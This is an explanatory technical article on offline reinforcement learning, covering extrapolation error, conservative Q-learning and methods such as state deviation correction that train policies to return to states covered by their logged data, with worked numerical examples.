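# Training offline reinforcement learning policies to return to familiar states

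## How an offline policy ends up in states its data never covered

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, to make a series of decisions that earn as much reward as possible. Usually the agent learns by acting, seeing what follows and adjusting. In offline reinforcement learning, it instead learns from a fixed log of past behaviour and has no new interaction with the world during training. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of health care, where letting a half-trained program treat patients is unacceptable but records of past treatment could serve as the log.

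No log covers every situation, so once the trained agent is running, it can reach one unlike anything in the log and may behave badly there. One line of work tries to fix this during training by adding noise to logged situations, working out which actions lead back toward the data, and training the agent to prefer those actions. Its four main methods are state deviation correction (SDC, 2022), out-of-sample state recovery (OSR, 2023), state correction and action suppression (SCAS, 2024) and density-aware safety perception (DASP, 2026). All four score well on benchmarks in the papers that introduced them, but it is harder to tell from the published tests whether the agents actually return to familiar states.

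### The log, the critic and the actor

The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a reward for each step, and dynamics (the probabilities of each next state given the current state and action). A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and its return is the discounted sum of the rewards it collects.

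The log is a list of transitions (s, a, r, s′), where s is a state, a is the action taken there, r is the reward, and s′ is the state that came next. Whatever produced the log is called the behaviour policy, even if it was a mixture of several half-trained agents or a person at the controls. The dataset support is the set of states in the log, together with the actions the log contains for each state.

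Most of the methods below train two neural networks, a critic and an actor. The critic, or Q-function, outputs Q(s, a), an estimate of the return that follows from taking action a in state s. The actor is the policy, and training moves it toward actions with high Q-values. The critic learns by matching its estimate for each logged transition to the target r + γ·Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the actor would now choose at s′.

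The critic's target uses Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the actor chooses in the next state s′. The log contains s′, but it may not contain a′ there, in which case Q(s′, a′) is a guess. Suppose the logged actions at s′ are worth 10 and several unlogged actions are really worth 8, but the critic's estimates for the unlogged ones range from 3 to 15. The actor chooses the action estimated at 15. With γ = 0.99, the target for the previous state then includes 14.85 instead of about 10, and further updates spread the error to earlier states in the log. An online agent would try the action, receive 8 and lower its estimate, but an offline agent can't collect the data that would correct the error.

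Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this extrapolation error and showed how badly it can hurt performance. They trained agents on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, from three kinds of log. In one test, two agents learned simultaneously from the same data with the same algorithm, but only one of them controlled the robot. The passive agent did much worse in every trial. In another test, an agent trained on a million transitions from an expert still failed. It drifted toward non-expert actions, and its value estimates diverged.

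### Two ways to keep actions close to the log

The first remedy is to constrain the policy to stay close to the behaviour policy. The second, also prominent in *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), is to make the critic pessimistic.

A policy constraint needs some measure of how far two policies differ. A common choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions P and R over the same outcomes x,

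KL(P‖R) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / R(x) ).

KL(P‖R) is zero when P and R agree, and it grows as R gives less probability to outcomes that P makes likely. Its value depends on the order of P and R. Suppose the logged actions at some state are split evenly between +0.5 and −0.5, and the policy picks +0.5 nine times in ten. KL(log‖policy) is then 0.51 and KL(policy‖log) is 0.37. If the policy always picks +0.5, the first becomes infinite, because the policy gives no probability to an action in the log, while the second rises only to 0.69. So a method that minimizes the first must cover both logged actions, while one that minimizes the second may choose only one of them.

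Conservative Q-learning (CQL) is the best-known pessimistic critic, and both SDC and OSR build on it. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the critic's ordinary error, so that the critic minimizes

α · ( average Q over the policy's actions − average Q over the logged actions ) + ½ · average of ( Q(s, a) − target )².

The weight α sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy chooses the same actions as the log, the penalty's two averages cancel. If it favors an unlogged action with an inflated estimate, the penalty lowers that estimate. Kumar and colleagues prove that if α is large enough, then with high probability the critic's average value for the policy does not exceed the true value at any state in the log.

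The guarantee covers only logged states, because every average in the formula is taken over them. Kumar and colleagues note that critic training never queries an unlogged state, so the shift in states does no harm during training but may still hurt the policy at test time.

### What the log leaves undecided

Ordinary training can fail to distinguish policies that differ only at states outside the data. In a made-up example, the state s is a single number and each action a, between −1 and 1, is added to it, so s′ = s + a. The log records an agent that stays at state 0 by always taking action 0. The policies a = 0.2·s and a = −0.2·s both choose 0 at state 0, as the log does. Both therefore have zero KL divergence from the behaviour policy, the same CQL penalty, and the same value for every other quantity that ordinary training computes from this log.

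Now start the agent at 0.1. Under the first policy the state goes to 0.12, then 0.144; after ten steps it is 0.62 and after twenty it is 3.83. Under the second it is 0.08 after one step and 0.011 after ten. The two actions at 0.1 differ by only 0.04, and which policy comes out of training depends on accidents of the network. (A third policy, which does nothing anywhere, stays at 0.1 and carries every later disturbance along with it.)

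The example is contrived. A real log contains many neighbouring states, and a network fitted to them will often choose sensible actions in the states between them. Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2022), who introduced SDC in *State Deviation Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, concede that the problem is not severe with large datasets but appears with modest ones.

One theoretical argument for policy constraints, noted by Levine and colleagues, is that limiting how far a policy's actions depart from the behaviour policy's also limits how far its states can depart. Jiang, Yao and Tan (2023) respond in *Recovering from Out-of-sample States via Inverse Dynamics in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the OSR paper, that this bound is very loose. The bound also assumes that both policies start in the same states and act in the same environment, so it doesn't cover an agent that starts somewhere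 new or is pushed off course.

### Where the deviation comes from

An out-of-distribution (OOD) state is one outside the dataset's support. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the SCAS paper, defines the problem as the existence of states that the policy reaches in the test environment but that have zero density in the data. Taken literally, this definition is too strict for a finite log of continuous measurements, where almost no state recurs exactly. *Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Jiang and Tan, 2026), the DASP paper, uses a more workable definition, which includes any state that the behaviour policy rarely visited.

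The most familiar cause is that the policy takes an action missing from the dataset, which can lead to a state that is also missing. No constraint on the policy's actions prevents this completely.

A policy can also start in a state its data never covered. Zhang and colleagues give the example of HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Its start state has 17 dimensions, and at each reset the simulator draws each one at random from between −0.1 and 0.1. The standard log for the task has up to 1,000,000 samples but only about 1,000 start states. Halving each of the 17 ranges divides the possible start states into 131,072 boxes, and 1,000 starts can occupy less than 1 percent of them. Nearly every test run therefore begins in a box where no logged run began. These starts are still close to the data because the ranges are narrow, but over a run of a thousand steps, even a slowly growing deviation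 can become significant.

Random dynamics can also take an agent to a state outside the data, even when it repeats a logged action in the same state. An action can have several outcomes, and the log may include only some of them. If an outcome has a 5 percent chance and the log contains three tries of that action in that state, there is about an 86 percent chance that the outcome is missing from the log.

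The last cause is an outside force, such as wind or a person bumping into a robot. Jiang, Yao and Tan give an example with Walker2d, a simulated walking robot whose policy was trained with CQL. An external force knocks the robot into a state missing from the dataset, and frames ten steps apart show it taking one unreliable action after another until it falls. This is a single picture, not a measurement, but it illustrates the mechanism.

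A perfect constraint on actions would remove only the first of these causes. It also doesn't help once the agent is in an out-of-distribution state, where Jiang, Jiang and Tan say such methods give it little recourse. They are arguing for their own alternative, but the one-number example supports their point, because ordinary training has no term that covers such states.

### The benchmark and its scores

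Almost all the published evidence comes from D4RL (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a collection of logs with matching simulators made for offline learning. An agent trains on a log and then runs in the matching simulator, which scores it. D4RL is still in use, and Kim and Oh (2026) test their method on it in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

Two families of task matter here. The first uses the MuJoCo physics simulator and asks three simulated robots, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, to run. Each robot comes with logs of several grades:

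| Grade | What produced the log | Transitions |
|---|---|---|
| random | a policy with random initial weights | 1,000,000 |
| medium | a policy whose training stopped early, at roughly a third of expert performance | 1,000,000 |
| medium-replay | everything recorded while that policy was training | 101,000 (HalfCheetah), 100,930 (Walker2d), 200,920 (Hopper) |
| medium-expert | equal parts medium and expert | 2,000,000 |
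| expert | a fully trained policy | 1,000,000 |

In the second family, AntMaze, a four-legged robot has to walk through a maze to a goal. The maze sizes are umaze, medium and large. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so the agent gets no feedback on its progress along the way. The robot walked between hand-picked places in the "play" logs and between random ones in the "diverse" logs, so an agent often has to join pieces of different logged walks to reach the test goal.

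Raw rewards differ wildly between tasks, so researchers report a normalized score:

100 × (score − random score) / (expert score − random score).

A score of 0 is the average return of an agent that acts at random, and 100 is the return of a reference expert. On HalfCheetah, the expert's raw return is 12,135. A policy that only copied the actions in the medium log had a return of 4,196, or a score of 36.1. Scores above 100 are common on the better logs. For AntMaze, 100 is an estimate of the best possible result, so the score is roughly the percentage of runs that reach the goal.

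The normalized score measures only reward, so a robot that leaves the states covered by the dataset but still runs fast scores the same as an equally fast one that stays within them. Recovery, meaning that the agent returns to those states after a displacement, needs a separate measurement.

### The shared recipe

The methods rely on learned models of the environment's dynamics. A forward dynamics model predicts the next state from the current state and action, while an inverse dynamics model predicts the action that led from one state to the next.

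Give the one-number system a new log. From state 2.0 it now contains a = +0.5, leading to 2.5, and a = −0.5, leading to 1.5, equally often. For 2.0 and +0.5 a good forward model returns 2.5. For the pair 2.0 and 1.5 a good inverse model returns −0.5. Training then goes through four steps, many times over:

1. Perturb a logged state s with a little random noise to get a perturbed state ŝ, which stands in for an unfamiliar one. Here the noise moves 2.0 to 2.3.
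2. Feed ŝ to the current policy and take the action that comes out. Suppose that it is +0.5, a carry-over from 2.0.
3. Judge where the action leads. From 2.3 it leads to 2.8, while the logged next states are 1.5 and 2.5.
4. Adjust the policy so that its action at ŝ does better on that judgement.

Step 4 keeps the ordinary objective, in which the policy maximizes the critic's estimate at logged states, and adds the judgement at ŝ as a separately weighted term. This is the return term, where "return" means returning to the data, not the sum of rewards.

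The methods differ mainly in step 3. SDC and SCAS compare the predicted next state with logged ones, and SCAS favors logged states with high value. DASP estimates how dense the data are where the agent would land. OSR skips the prediction and compares the policy's action with the one an inverse model gives for reaching the logged next state. Every method trains its model on the same log as the policy, so the model's output at 2.3 is also partly an extrapolation. Zhang and colleagues reduce this risk by predicting only one step ahead, where they expect the model to be accurate.

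## Adding noise to logged states to imitate unfamiliar ones

All four methods train on perturbed states as stand-ins for unfamiliar ones. For a logged state s, the perturbed state is

ŝ = s + β·ε,

where ε has one entry for each dimension of the state, each entry is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the constant β sets the size of the noise. Zhang and colleagues used this formula in SDC, and Jiang, Yao and Tan kept it in OSR. The SCAS and DASP papers write σ in place of β.

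SDC and DASP add new noise to each batch of logged states during training, so a logged state yields a different ŝ each time it is sampled. OSR first makes a perturbed copy of the whole log and adds it to the original, so its return term applies to both logged and perturbed states.

### How large the noise is

Zhang and colleagues describe β as a small constant, as do Jiang, Yao and Tan in their main text. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024) use σ = 0.003 for SCAS on every dataset. They also normalize the states, subtracting each dimension's average and dividing by its standard deviation, except on the large AntMaze mazes.

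Normalization matters because a robot's state mixes quantities with different units. Suppose that in the log, a joint angle has a standard deviation of 0.2 and a speed has a standard deviation of 5. Without normalization, β = 0.1 adds noise of half a standard deviation to the angle and a fiftieth of a standard deviation to the speed. With normalization, it adds noise of a tenth of a standard deviation to both.

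The total displacement also grows with the number of dimensions. Its squared length is β² times the sum of d squared draws, each averaging 1, so the typical length is about β·√d. For HalfCheetah's 17 dimensions and β = 0.1, that gives 0.1 × 4.12 = 0.41. The lengths cluster tightly around this value, and fewer than one draw in a thousand is shorter than 0.2, whereas in one dimension the most likely draws are those closest to zero. Jiang, Jiang and Tan describe DASP's noise as a Gaussian ball of radius σ around s, but in 17 dimensions a typical draw lies about 4σ from s.

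In HalfCheetah, two random start states typically lie about 0.34 apart in raw units, and a new start is roughly 0.2 from the nearest of 1,000 logged ones. Zhang and colleagues expect the perturbed starts to cover most of the possible ones. To move a start by 0.2, the noise needs a β of about 0.05.

SCAS adds very little noise compared with the typical distance between logged states. In normalized units, two states picked at random from the log are typically √(2d) apart in any task, where d is the number of state dimensions. Noise with standard deviation σ moves a state by σ·√d, which is σ/√2 of that distance, or about 0.2 percent for σ = 0.003.

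### Whether a perturbed state is really unfamiliar

In the one-number system, with β = 0.3 and a draw of ε = 1, the logged state 2.0 becomes 2.3. The example assumes the log has no other data near 2.3.

A real log provides no such assurance. Suppose the behaviour policy had also visited 2.3 on another run, taken a = +1 and collected a large reward at 3.3. The critic would then be trained on good evidence for a = +1 at that state. But SDC and OSR take their targets from the states that followed s, here 1.5 and 2.5, so their return terms would pull the policy away from that action, and the agent would lose reward because of an unnecessary correction.

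This is less of a worry for a robot whose state has many dimensions, provided the noise is large enough. If a robot repeats one gait, its logged states lie close to a closed loop in 17-dimensional space. Noise in a random direction has, on average, only a seventeenth of its squared length along the loop, and the rest moves the state off it. With β = 0.1, the perturbed state ends up about 0.40 from the loop, so ŝ is unfamiliar if the gait varies by less than that from stride to stride.

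With very small noise, ŝ is almost the same as s. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that a large portion of SCAS's perturbed states fall near or almost on the original. The return term still has an effect there, since it restricts where the policy may go from states the log already covers. Zhang and colleagues similarly point out that, even without noise, SDC differs from a policy constraint because it restricts the states that actions lead to, not the actions themselves. This restriction may well be useful, but it keeps the agent in familiar states and doesn't train it to return from unfamiliar ones.

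### Whether it resembles a real deviation

Some perturbed states are physically impossible. Noise added independently to each state variable can lower a robot's torso without changing its leg angles, which puts a foot through the floor, or it can bend a joint past its limit. A learned dynamics model still predicts a next state for such an input, but no log or simulator run could have supplied training data for it. Other perturbed states are possible but unusual, such as a knee swinging fast during a phase when it is normally still.

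The formula also assumes that a state can change by a small amount, and Mao and colleagues name discrete settings as a limitation of SCAS. If the states in the one-number system had to be integers, 2.3 would not be a valid state, and rounding it would give back 2. The same problem arises with a patient's blood type or an agent's square in a grid. Replacing either at random gives a valid value, but not necessarily one near the original.

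Real deviations also have a pattern that independent noise lacks. A push on a robot's torso changes its tilt, speed and joint angles together, so it moves the state in one particular direction. Independent noise is spread over all 17 dimensions of the state. With β = 0.1, it moves the state by 0.41 in total, but by only about 0.1 along the direction of any given push. Imitating a push of 0.41 would take a draw more than four standard deviations out in that direction, which happens about twice in 100,000 draws. A policy can therefore train on many states that are as far from the data as a pushed robot's state but almost never resemble it.

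A single draw of noise also does not imitate a slow drift. The errors that build up over a run come from the policy and tend to repeat at similar states, whereas each draw of noise has a new direction.

Jiang, Yao and Tan mention adversarial attacks, which look for the small disturbance that does the most harm, as a more complex way to perturb the states. *Compositional Conservatism* (2024) instead generates states outside the data with a reverse dynamics model, which predicts the previous state from the next state and the action. It runs this model from logged states with actions picked at random from the log, but keeps each run in a consistent direction so that it moves away from the data.

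In the one-number system, stepping backward from 2.5 with a = −0.5 gives 3.0, and a second step gives 3.5. Both states are unfamiliar, but the actions that lead back are already known, because two steps of −0.5 go from 3.5 to 2.5. States made this way also keep the relations between dimensions that the dynamics impose, as far as the reverse model is accurate. The model's accuracy is the weak point, since it has to predict states further and further from its training data.

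### How far back one step can reach

The agent must also be able to return to a logged state after the noise is added. With |a| at most 1, it can move from 2.3 to anywhere between 1.3 and 3.3, so it can reach both logged next states, 1.5 (with a = −0.8) and 2.5 (with a = +0.2).

If the noise moves 2.0 to 4.0, reaching 2.5 would take a = −1.5, which the system doesn't allow. The best allowed action, −1, leads to 3.0, which is 0.5 short. Both targets are within reach if the noise is at most 0.5 in magnitude, and neither is if it exceeds 1.5. With β = 0.3, about 10 percent of draws put at least one target out of reach, and almost none put both out of reach. With β = 1, the figures are 62 percent and 13 percent.

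Jiang, Yao and Tan add noise to a logged state s to get a perturbed state ŝ, and they want the agent to move from ŝ to the logged next state s′, which they leave unperturbed. They assume that the agent can reach s′ from ŝ because ŝ is close to s. Their theory also covers only perturbed states close to a logged one. Using less noise makes the assumption safer, but it also makes the perturbed states more like the logged ones.

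A single action may barely change the position of a machine with momentum. Suppose a cart's state is its position and speed, each step lasts 0.05 seconds, and the action is an acceleration of at most 10 units. One action can change the speed by up to 0.5 but the position by only 0.0125 within that step. If noise shifts the position by 0.1, the quickest full correction takes four steps, two to accelerate toward the logged path and two to brake.

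A rule that optimizes one step at a time does far worse. Suppose it sets the acceleration to minimize the sum of the squared errors in position and speed after that step. Any change in speed counts as an error immediately, while the position hardly improves. The rule therefore gives an acceleration of just −0.05, and the position error shrinks by about an eighth of a percent per step, so halving it takes about 550 steps.

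This result depends heavily on how the state is scaled. If speed varies five times as much as position in the log, normalization gives errors in speed less weight, and the halving time drops to about 22 steps. The four methods use measures other than squared error, and their critics account for later steps, but the return term in each covers only a single step.

### What happens when the noise changes

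Zhang and colleagues tested different values of β alongside their GridWorld experiment, in which the agent starts slightly outside the region where the logged runs began. A large β lowered performance, which they explain by the target being too far from the state the agent would reach to work as a training signal. With a small β, the policy never trained on unfamiliar states and failed the task.

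The running example shows the same two failures. At 4.0 the policy can't reach either target, while a β of 0.01 would keep nearly every perturbed state between 1.97 and 2.03, so training would not determine the action at 2.3. The right β is easy to find in GridWorld because its designers chose how far outside the logged region the agent would start. Someone who deploys a policy usually doesn't know how far outside that region it will end up.

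Mao and colleagues ran a similar study of σ on four AntMaze tasks. Scores were best at σ = 0.001 or 0.01 and worse at σ = 0 and σ = 1. The drop at σ = 1 is unsurprising because, where the states are normalized, noise of that size moves a state 71 percent of the typical distance between two random logged states. The noisy state ŝ then has little relation to the s that supplies its target.

The poor result at σ = 0 is better evidence that the noise helps, but it doesn't show that the noise teaches the policy to recover. The best settings move a state by less than 1 percent of that typical distance, so they can imitate only slight deviations. Noise this small may help just by smoothing the policy, so that it chooses similar actions at neighbouring states. A good score could come from this smoothing or from an ability to return to familiar states.

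### Recording real recoveries

Jiang, Yao and Tan support their use of noise by citing DART, a method that Laskey, Lee and colleagues published in 2017 for imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy a demonstrator. DART adds the noise at a different stage, disturbing the demonstrator's actions during data collection, so the demonstrator drifts off course and has to correct, and the log records the correction.

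Suppose a demonstrator in the one-number system is at 2.0 and chooses +0.5, but a disturbance of +0.3 carries the state to 2.8. The demonstrator responds with −0.3 and gets back to 2.5. The log now contains the state 2.8, the action −0.3 and the result 2.5, all recorded rather than predicted by a model. The system was therefore able to reach that state, the action is within the limits, and the return happened. If the return takes four steps, as it does for the cart, the log can contain all four.

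Adding noise to a finished log does not supply the action to take from the noisy state or its result, so the four methods have to get both from learned models. Their advantage is that they work with existing data. DART needs control over data collection, and it disturbs the real system, which would be hard to justify with patients. It also needs a demonstrator who knows how to recover. Disturbing the untrained policy behind D4RL's random logs would produce a log that covers more states but contains few deliberate returns to familiar ones.

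## Matching the predicted next state to the data: state deviation correction (SDC)

SDC, the earliest of the four methods, uses a learned forward dynamics model to predict the agent's next state from a perturbed state, and trains the policy so that this prediction matches the next states the behaviour policy tended to reach from the original state. Zhang and colleagues build SDC on soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm with two critics and a policy that samples its actions from a learned distribution.

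### The two learned models

The forward model, M, is an ensemble of neural networks that learn the same task separately. Each network takes a state and an action and outputs a normal distribution over the next state and the reward, with a mean and a variance for every quantity. The design comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018). In that paper, each network's variance represents randomness in the environment, such as a foot that sometimes slips. Differences between the networks reflect a shortage of data, because each network trains on a different resampling of the log and their predictions can differ where the log has little or no data.

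Zhang and colleagues call the individual networks Bayesian, but the 2018 paper warns against confusing such networks with Bayesian inference. A single network can make a wrong prediction with a small variance at a state far from its training data, and only disagreement within the ensemble can signal the error.

The state transition model, U, takes only a state as input, not an action, and outputs a next state. It therefore learns where the behaviour policy went from each state, regardless of which actions it took. From state 2.0 in the running example, U should output 1.5 half the time and 2.5 the other half.

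U is a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE). During training, an encoder network turns a logged pair (s, s′) into a short random code, and a decoder network learns to rebuild s′ from s and the code. A penalty keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution. To generate a next state, the decoder takes s and a code drawn from that distribution.

Zhang and colleagues chose this design because U has to reproduce the shape of the distribution. A single normal distribution fitted to 1.5 and 2.5 would peak at 2.0, where the behaviour policy never went from that state. The CVAE can assign some codes to 1.5 and others to 2.5, but a decoder whose output varies smoothly with the code must also produce some states in between.

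### One training update

Both models train alongside the policy, so in the early updates the policy learns from poor predictions. Each update goes as follows, with the values from the running example:

1. Draw a batch of logged transitions and train M and U on it.
2. Add noise to each logged state s. Here 2.0 becomes ŝ = 2.3.
3. Feed ŝ to the policy, and feed ŝ and the policy's action to M, to get four predicted next states. If the policy still chooses +0.5, all four are close to 2.8.
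4. Feed the original state s to U to get four target states, for instance 1.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 1.5.
5. Adjust the policy to raise the critic's estimate at s and to bring the predicted states closer to the targets.
6. Update the two critics with CQL.

In step 5, the weights of M stay fixed and no gradient flows into U. Otherwise, training could shrink the distance by changing the prediction or the target without changing the action.

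### Where the agent should land

Zhang and colleagues define the target as the state the agent would reach by following the behaviour policy from s, not from ŝ. This is usually not the logged state nearest to ŝ. When ŝ is 2.3, the nearest logged state is 2.5, so a method that aimed for the nearest one would always choose +0.2. SDC also trains the policy to reach 1.5, which is 0.8 away.

Aiming for the behaviour policy's next state makes sense for a moving machine. The logged state nearest to a stumbling robot may be the one it has just left, and going back there would mean reversing the stride. The behaviour policy's next state continues the stride, and the log usually contains the action that followed it. The drawback is that a single action has to cover both the ordinary step and the displacement. Reaching 1.5 takes an action of −0.5 from 2.0 but −0.8 from 2.3. The previous section's cart,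 which has momentum, can't make up the difference in one step.

Noise can also turn two logged states into the same ŝ. If the log also held a transition from 2.6 to 3.1, noise of −0.3 would turn 2.6 into 2.3 as well. Training would then push the policy at 2.3 toward 1.5, 2.5 and 3.1, and the policy would have to compromise between them.

SDC's targets follow the frequencies of next states in the log, regardless of the reward those states lead to. If the behaviour policy had taken −0.5 nine times in ten, U would output 1.5 nine times in ten, even if 2.5 led to far more reward. In *Contextual Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Yao and Tan (2023) object that mechanically returning to the data may not be the best behaviour, and that there is no evidence that it is. They describe an "aggressive" variant that adds the immediate reward at ŝ to the return term. Zhang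 and colleagues' forward model already predicts that reward, but SDC's return term doesn't use it. The variant can still favour an action that has a good immediate reward but leads somewhere bad. Jiang and colleagues were also arguing for their own method, but their objection holds in the running example, where SDC gives the policy no reason to prefer one target over the other.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

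In step 5, SDC measures the distance between two sets of states using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the two distributions as wholes. Matching the states one by one would not work, because the first predicted state need not correspond to the first target.

Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, developed the MMD to judge from samples whether two distributions differ. Take a family of smooth functions, and for each function f compare its average under distribution P with its average under distribution R. The MMD is the largest difference that any function in the family produces. For a suitable family, defined by a similarity function k called a kernel, it has a simple formula:

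MMD²(P, R) = E[k(x, x′)] − 2·E[k(x, y)] + E[k(y, y′)],

where x and x′ are independent draws from P, y and y′ are independent draws from R, and E means the average. The MMD is small when draws from P resemble draws from R as much as they resemble one another.

SDC uses Gaussian kernels, k(u, v) = exp(−(u − v)² / 2h²), which equal 1 for identical states and fall toward 0 as the states move apart, more quickly when the width h is smaller. With this kernel, as Gretton and colleagues explain, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are the same. By contrast, a polynomial kernel of degree two can't distinguish distributions that share a mean and a variance.

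KL divergence, by contrast, requires the probability that each distribution assigns to an outcome. The MMD needs only samples, which is all that U provides. For samples x₁ … xₙ and y₁ … yₘ the estimate is

MMD² ≈ (1/n²)·Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/nm)·Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ) + (1/m²)·Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ),

and SDC sets n = m = 4, so each sum has 16 terms.

Zhang and colleagues don't give h in their main text, so take h = 1 in the running example. The table compares four ways of acting at 2.3. It gives the MMD between the agent's true next states and the behaviour policy's, and the average value that the 4-against-4 estimate would take:

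| Action at 2.3 | Lands at | MMD | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| always +0.5 | 2.8 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| always +0.2 | 2.5 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| always −0.3 | 2.0 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| +0.2 or −0.8, equally often | 2.5 or 1.5 | 0 | 0.24 |

Only a policy that mixes +0.2 and −0.8 matches both targets. The usual soft actor-critic policy can't do this because it draws actions from a single bell curve, squashed to fit the action limits, and no such curve has its two peaks at +0.2 and −0.8. Its closest match is a wide curve centred near −0.3, which has an MMD of only about 0.03 with a standard deviation of 0.5, ignoring the action limits. Researchers commonly run a trained policy by taking the centre of its curve, in which case the agent would choose −0.3 and land at 2.0.

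That is harmless here because 2.0 is a logged state, but if the behaviour policy had sometimes passed an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, the midpoint would fall on the obstacle.

The last column of the table shows the effect of using only four samples. Gretton and colleagues note that this form of the estimate is biased upward. Two sets of four draws from the same distribution rarely match, so even the perfect policy scores 0.24 on average. The perfect policy's lead over always choosing −0.3 shrinks from 0.20 to 0.04.

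This looseness may be useful. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (2019) introduced BEAR, an offline method that uses the same estimate to keep the policy's actions close to logged ones. BEAR performed slightly but consistently better with 4 samples than with 10. The paper's explanation is that the MMD from a few samples mostly measures whether the actions stay within the range of the logged ones, and is less sensitive to how often each one occurs. Replacing the MMD with a KL divergence, which does compare frequencies, gave worse results on medium-quality data. The paper left direct constraints on the state distribution to future work, and SDC can be read as an attempt at one that applies the MMD to next states instead of actions.

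### The constrained objective and the critic

SDC's policy maximizes the average of Q(s, a) over logged states s and the policy's own actions there, subject to

average over logged s of MMD( M(ŝ, π(·|ŝ)), U(·|s) ) ≤ η,

where π(·|ŝ) is the policy's distribution of actions at ŝ and the threshold η is 0.05. Zhang and colleagues turn this into a single loss with a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that adjusts itself during training:

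L = −average Q(s, a) + λ·( average MMD − η ).

(The SDC paper uses α for the multiplier. I use λ to avoid confusion with the weight in CQL.) Training alternates between two updates, a procedure called dual gradient descent. One changes the policy to lower L. The other raises λ if the average MMD is above η and lowers it, though never below zero, if the average is below η. With an average MMD of 0.25 and a step size of 0.1, for example, λ would grow by 0.02 per update, and the return term would gain weight relative to the critic. BEAR uses the same procedure and threshold.

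How strict the 0.05 threshold is depends on the kernel width h. If U always returns one target and the policy always lands a small distance δ from it, the MMD is about δ/h, so the agent has to land within about 0.05h of the target. The MMD with this kernel cannot exceed √2 (about 1.41), so any higher threshold has no effect. The constraint applies to the average MMD over states, so one perturbed state in thirty could have an MMD of 1.4, meaning that the agent lands far from its target, and the average would still be under 0.05 if the rest matched perfectly.

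The estimate's upward bias creates the opposite problem. In the running example, no policy in the table gets an average estimate below 0.24, so unless the code caps λ, it would keep rising until the return term far outweighed the critic. The problem disappears if the behaviour policy's next states from a given s vary by less than about a tenth of h, which is plausible for a robot repeating one gait but less so for a log that mixes several policies.

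Zhang and colleagues tested several values of η and reported, alongside the GridWorld experiment, that the algorithm fails when η is too large because the constraint becomes too loose. This supports the claim that the term for returning to familiar states helps there, since weakening it causes the failure. The test is less informative about very small values of η, which might make the policy copy the behaviour policy and give up reward.

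The kernel may also explain Zhang and colleagues' poor results with large noise. Suppose the noise moves the state from 2.0 to 4.0 and the policy still chooses +0.5, so the agent lands at 4.5. With h = 0.25, the kernel value between 4.5 and the nearer target, 2.5, is about 10⁻¹⁴. Moving the landing point slightly in either direction leaves the MMD practically unchanged, so it provides no useful gradient for correcting the policy.

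SDC trains its critics using CQL with a fixed weight, equivalent to α = ½ in the formula given earlier. The target uses the lower of the two critics' values, a common way to limit overestimation. Like CQL's penalty, the Q term in the policy's loss covers only logged states, so at 2.3 only SDC's return term acts on the policy directly.

### The gradient through the forward model

To improve the action at ŝ, training has to compute how a small change in the action would change the MMD. This is the product of how the MMD changes with the predicted next state and how the predicted next state changes with the action. The second factor comes from M, evaluated at a perturbed state that is not in the log and often for an action that the log does not contain near that state.

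If M's predictions are off by a constant, the damage is limited. For example, if M predicts every next state 0.1 too high, the agent lands 0.1 too low. An error in how the prediction changes with the action is more serious. Suppose that at state 2.3, M predicts a next state of 2.3 + 0.5·a, but the true next state is 2.3 + a. To reach 2.5, the policy learns a = +0.4 and lands at 2.7.

Zhang and colleagues respond to concerns about the model by noting that SDC uses it to predict only one step ahead, whereas other methods train a policy on long imagined runs. Predicting a single step does keep errors from compounding. If every prediction is 5 percent too high and the errors multiply, the model is off by 5 percent after one step and by 165 percent after twenty. But the model can also be wrong because its inputs lie outside the data, and Zhang and colleagues do not address this.

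*Live in the Moment* (2022) compared the one-step errors of two dynamics models on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. One was an ordinary model, and the other adapted to the policy as it changed. Every 1,000 training steps, the experiment tested both on 1,000 samples collected with the current policy. The adapted model's error was much smaller, so an ordinary model can make large, avoidable one-step errors once the policy differs from the ones that produced its data. The agents in that experiment could gather new data as they learned, but an offline agent can't, so its model has no fresh samples to adapt to.

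A model with no error on the log can still give the wrong gradient. For example, if the behaviour policy always chooses a = −0.5·s and the true dynamics are s′ = s + a, then every logged next state is 0.5·s. The formula s′ = 0.25·s − 0.5·a fits these transitions equally well, because s and a always change together and their effects can't be separated using the log.

If noise moves the logged state from 1.0 to 1.3 and the target is 0.5, the right action under the true dynamics is −0.8. The false formula gives −0.35, which really takes the agent to 0.95. Repeating the logged action, −0.5, would have taken it to 0.8, so the correction leaves the agent farther from its target than no correction would. A third formula, s′ = 0.5·s, also fits the log perfectly, but it ignores the action and so would give the policy no gradient.

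Most logs are less extreme than this made-up one. Many of the D4RL logs come from soft actor-critic policies, which choose their actions partly at random. These logs therefore contain different actions in similar states, and a model can learn what each one does. A log from a nearly deterministic controller is closer to the made-up case.

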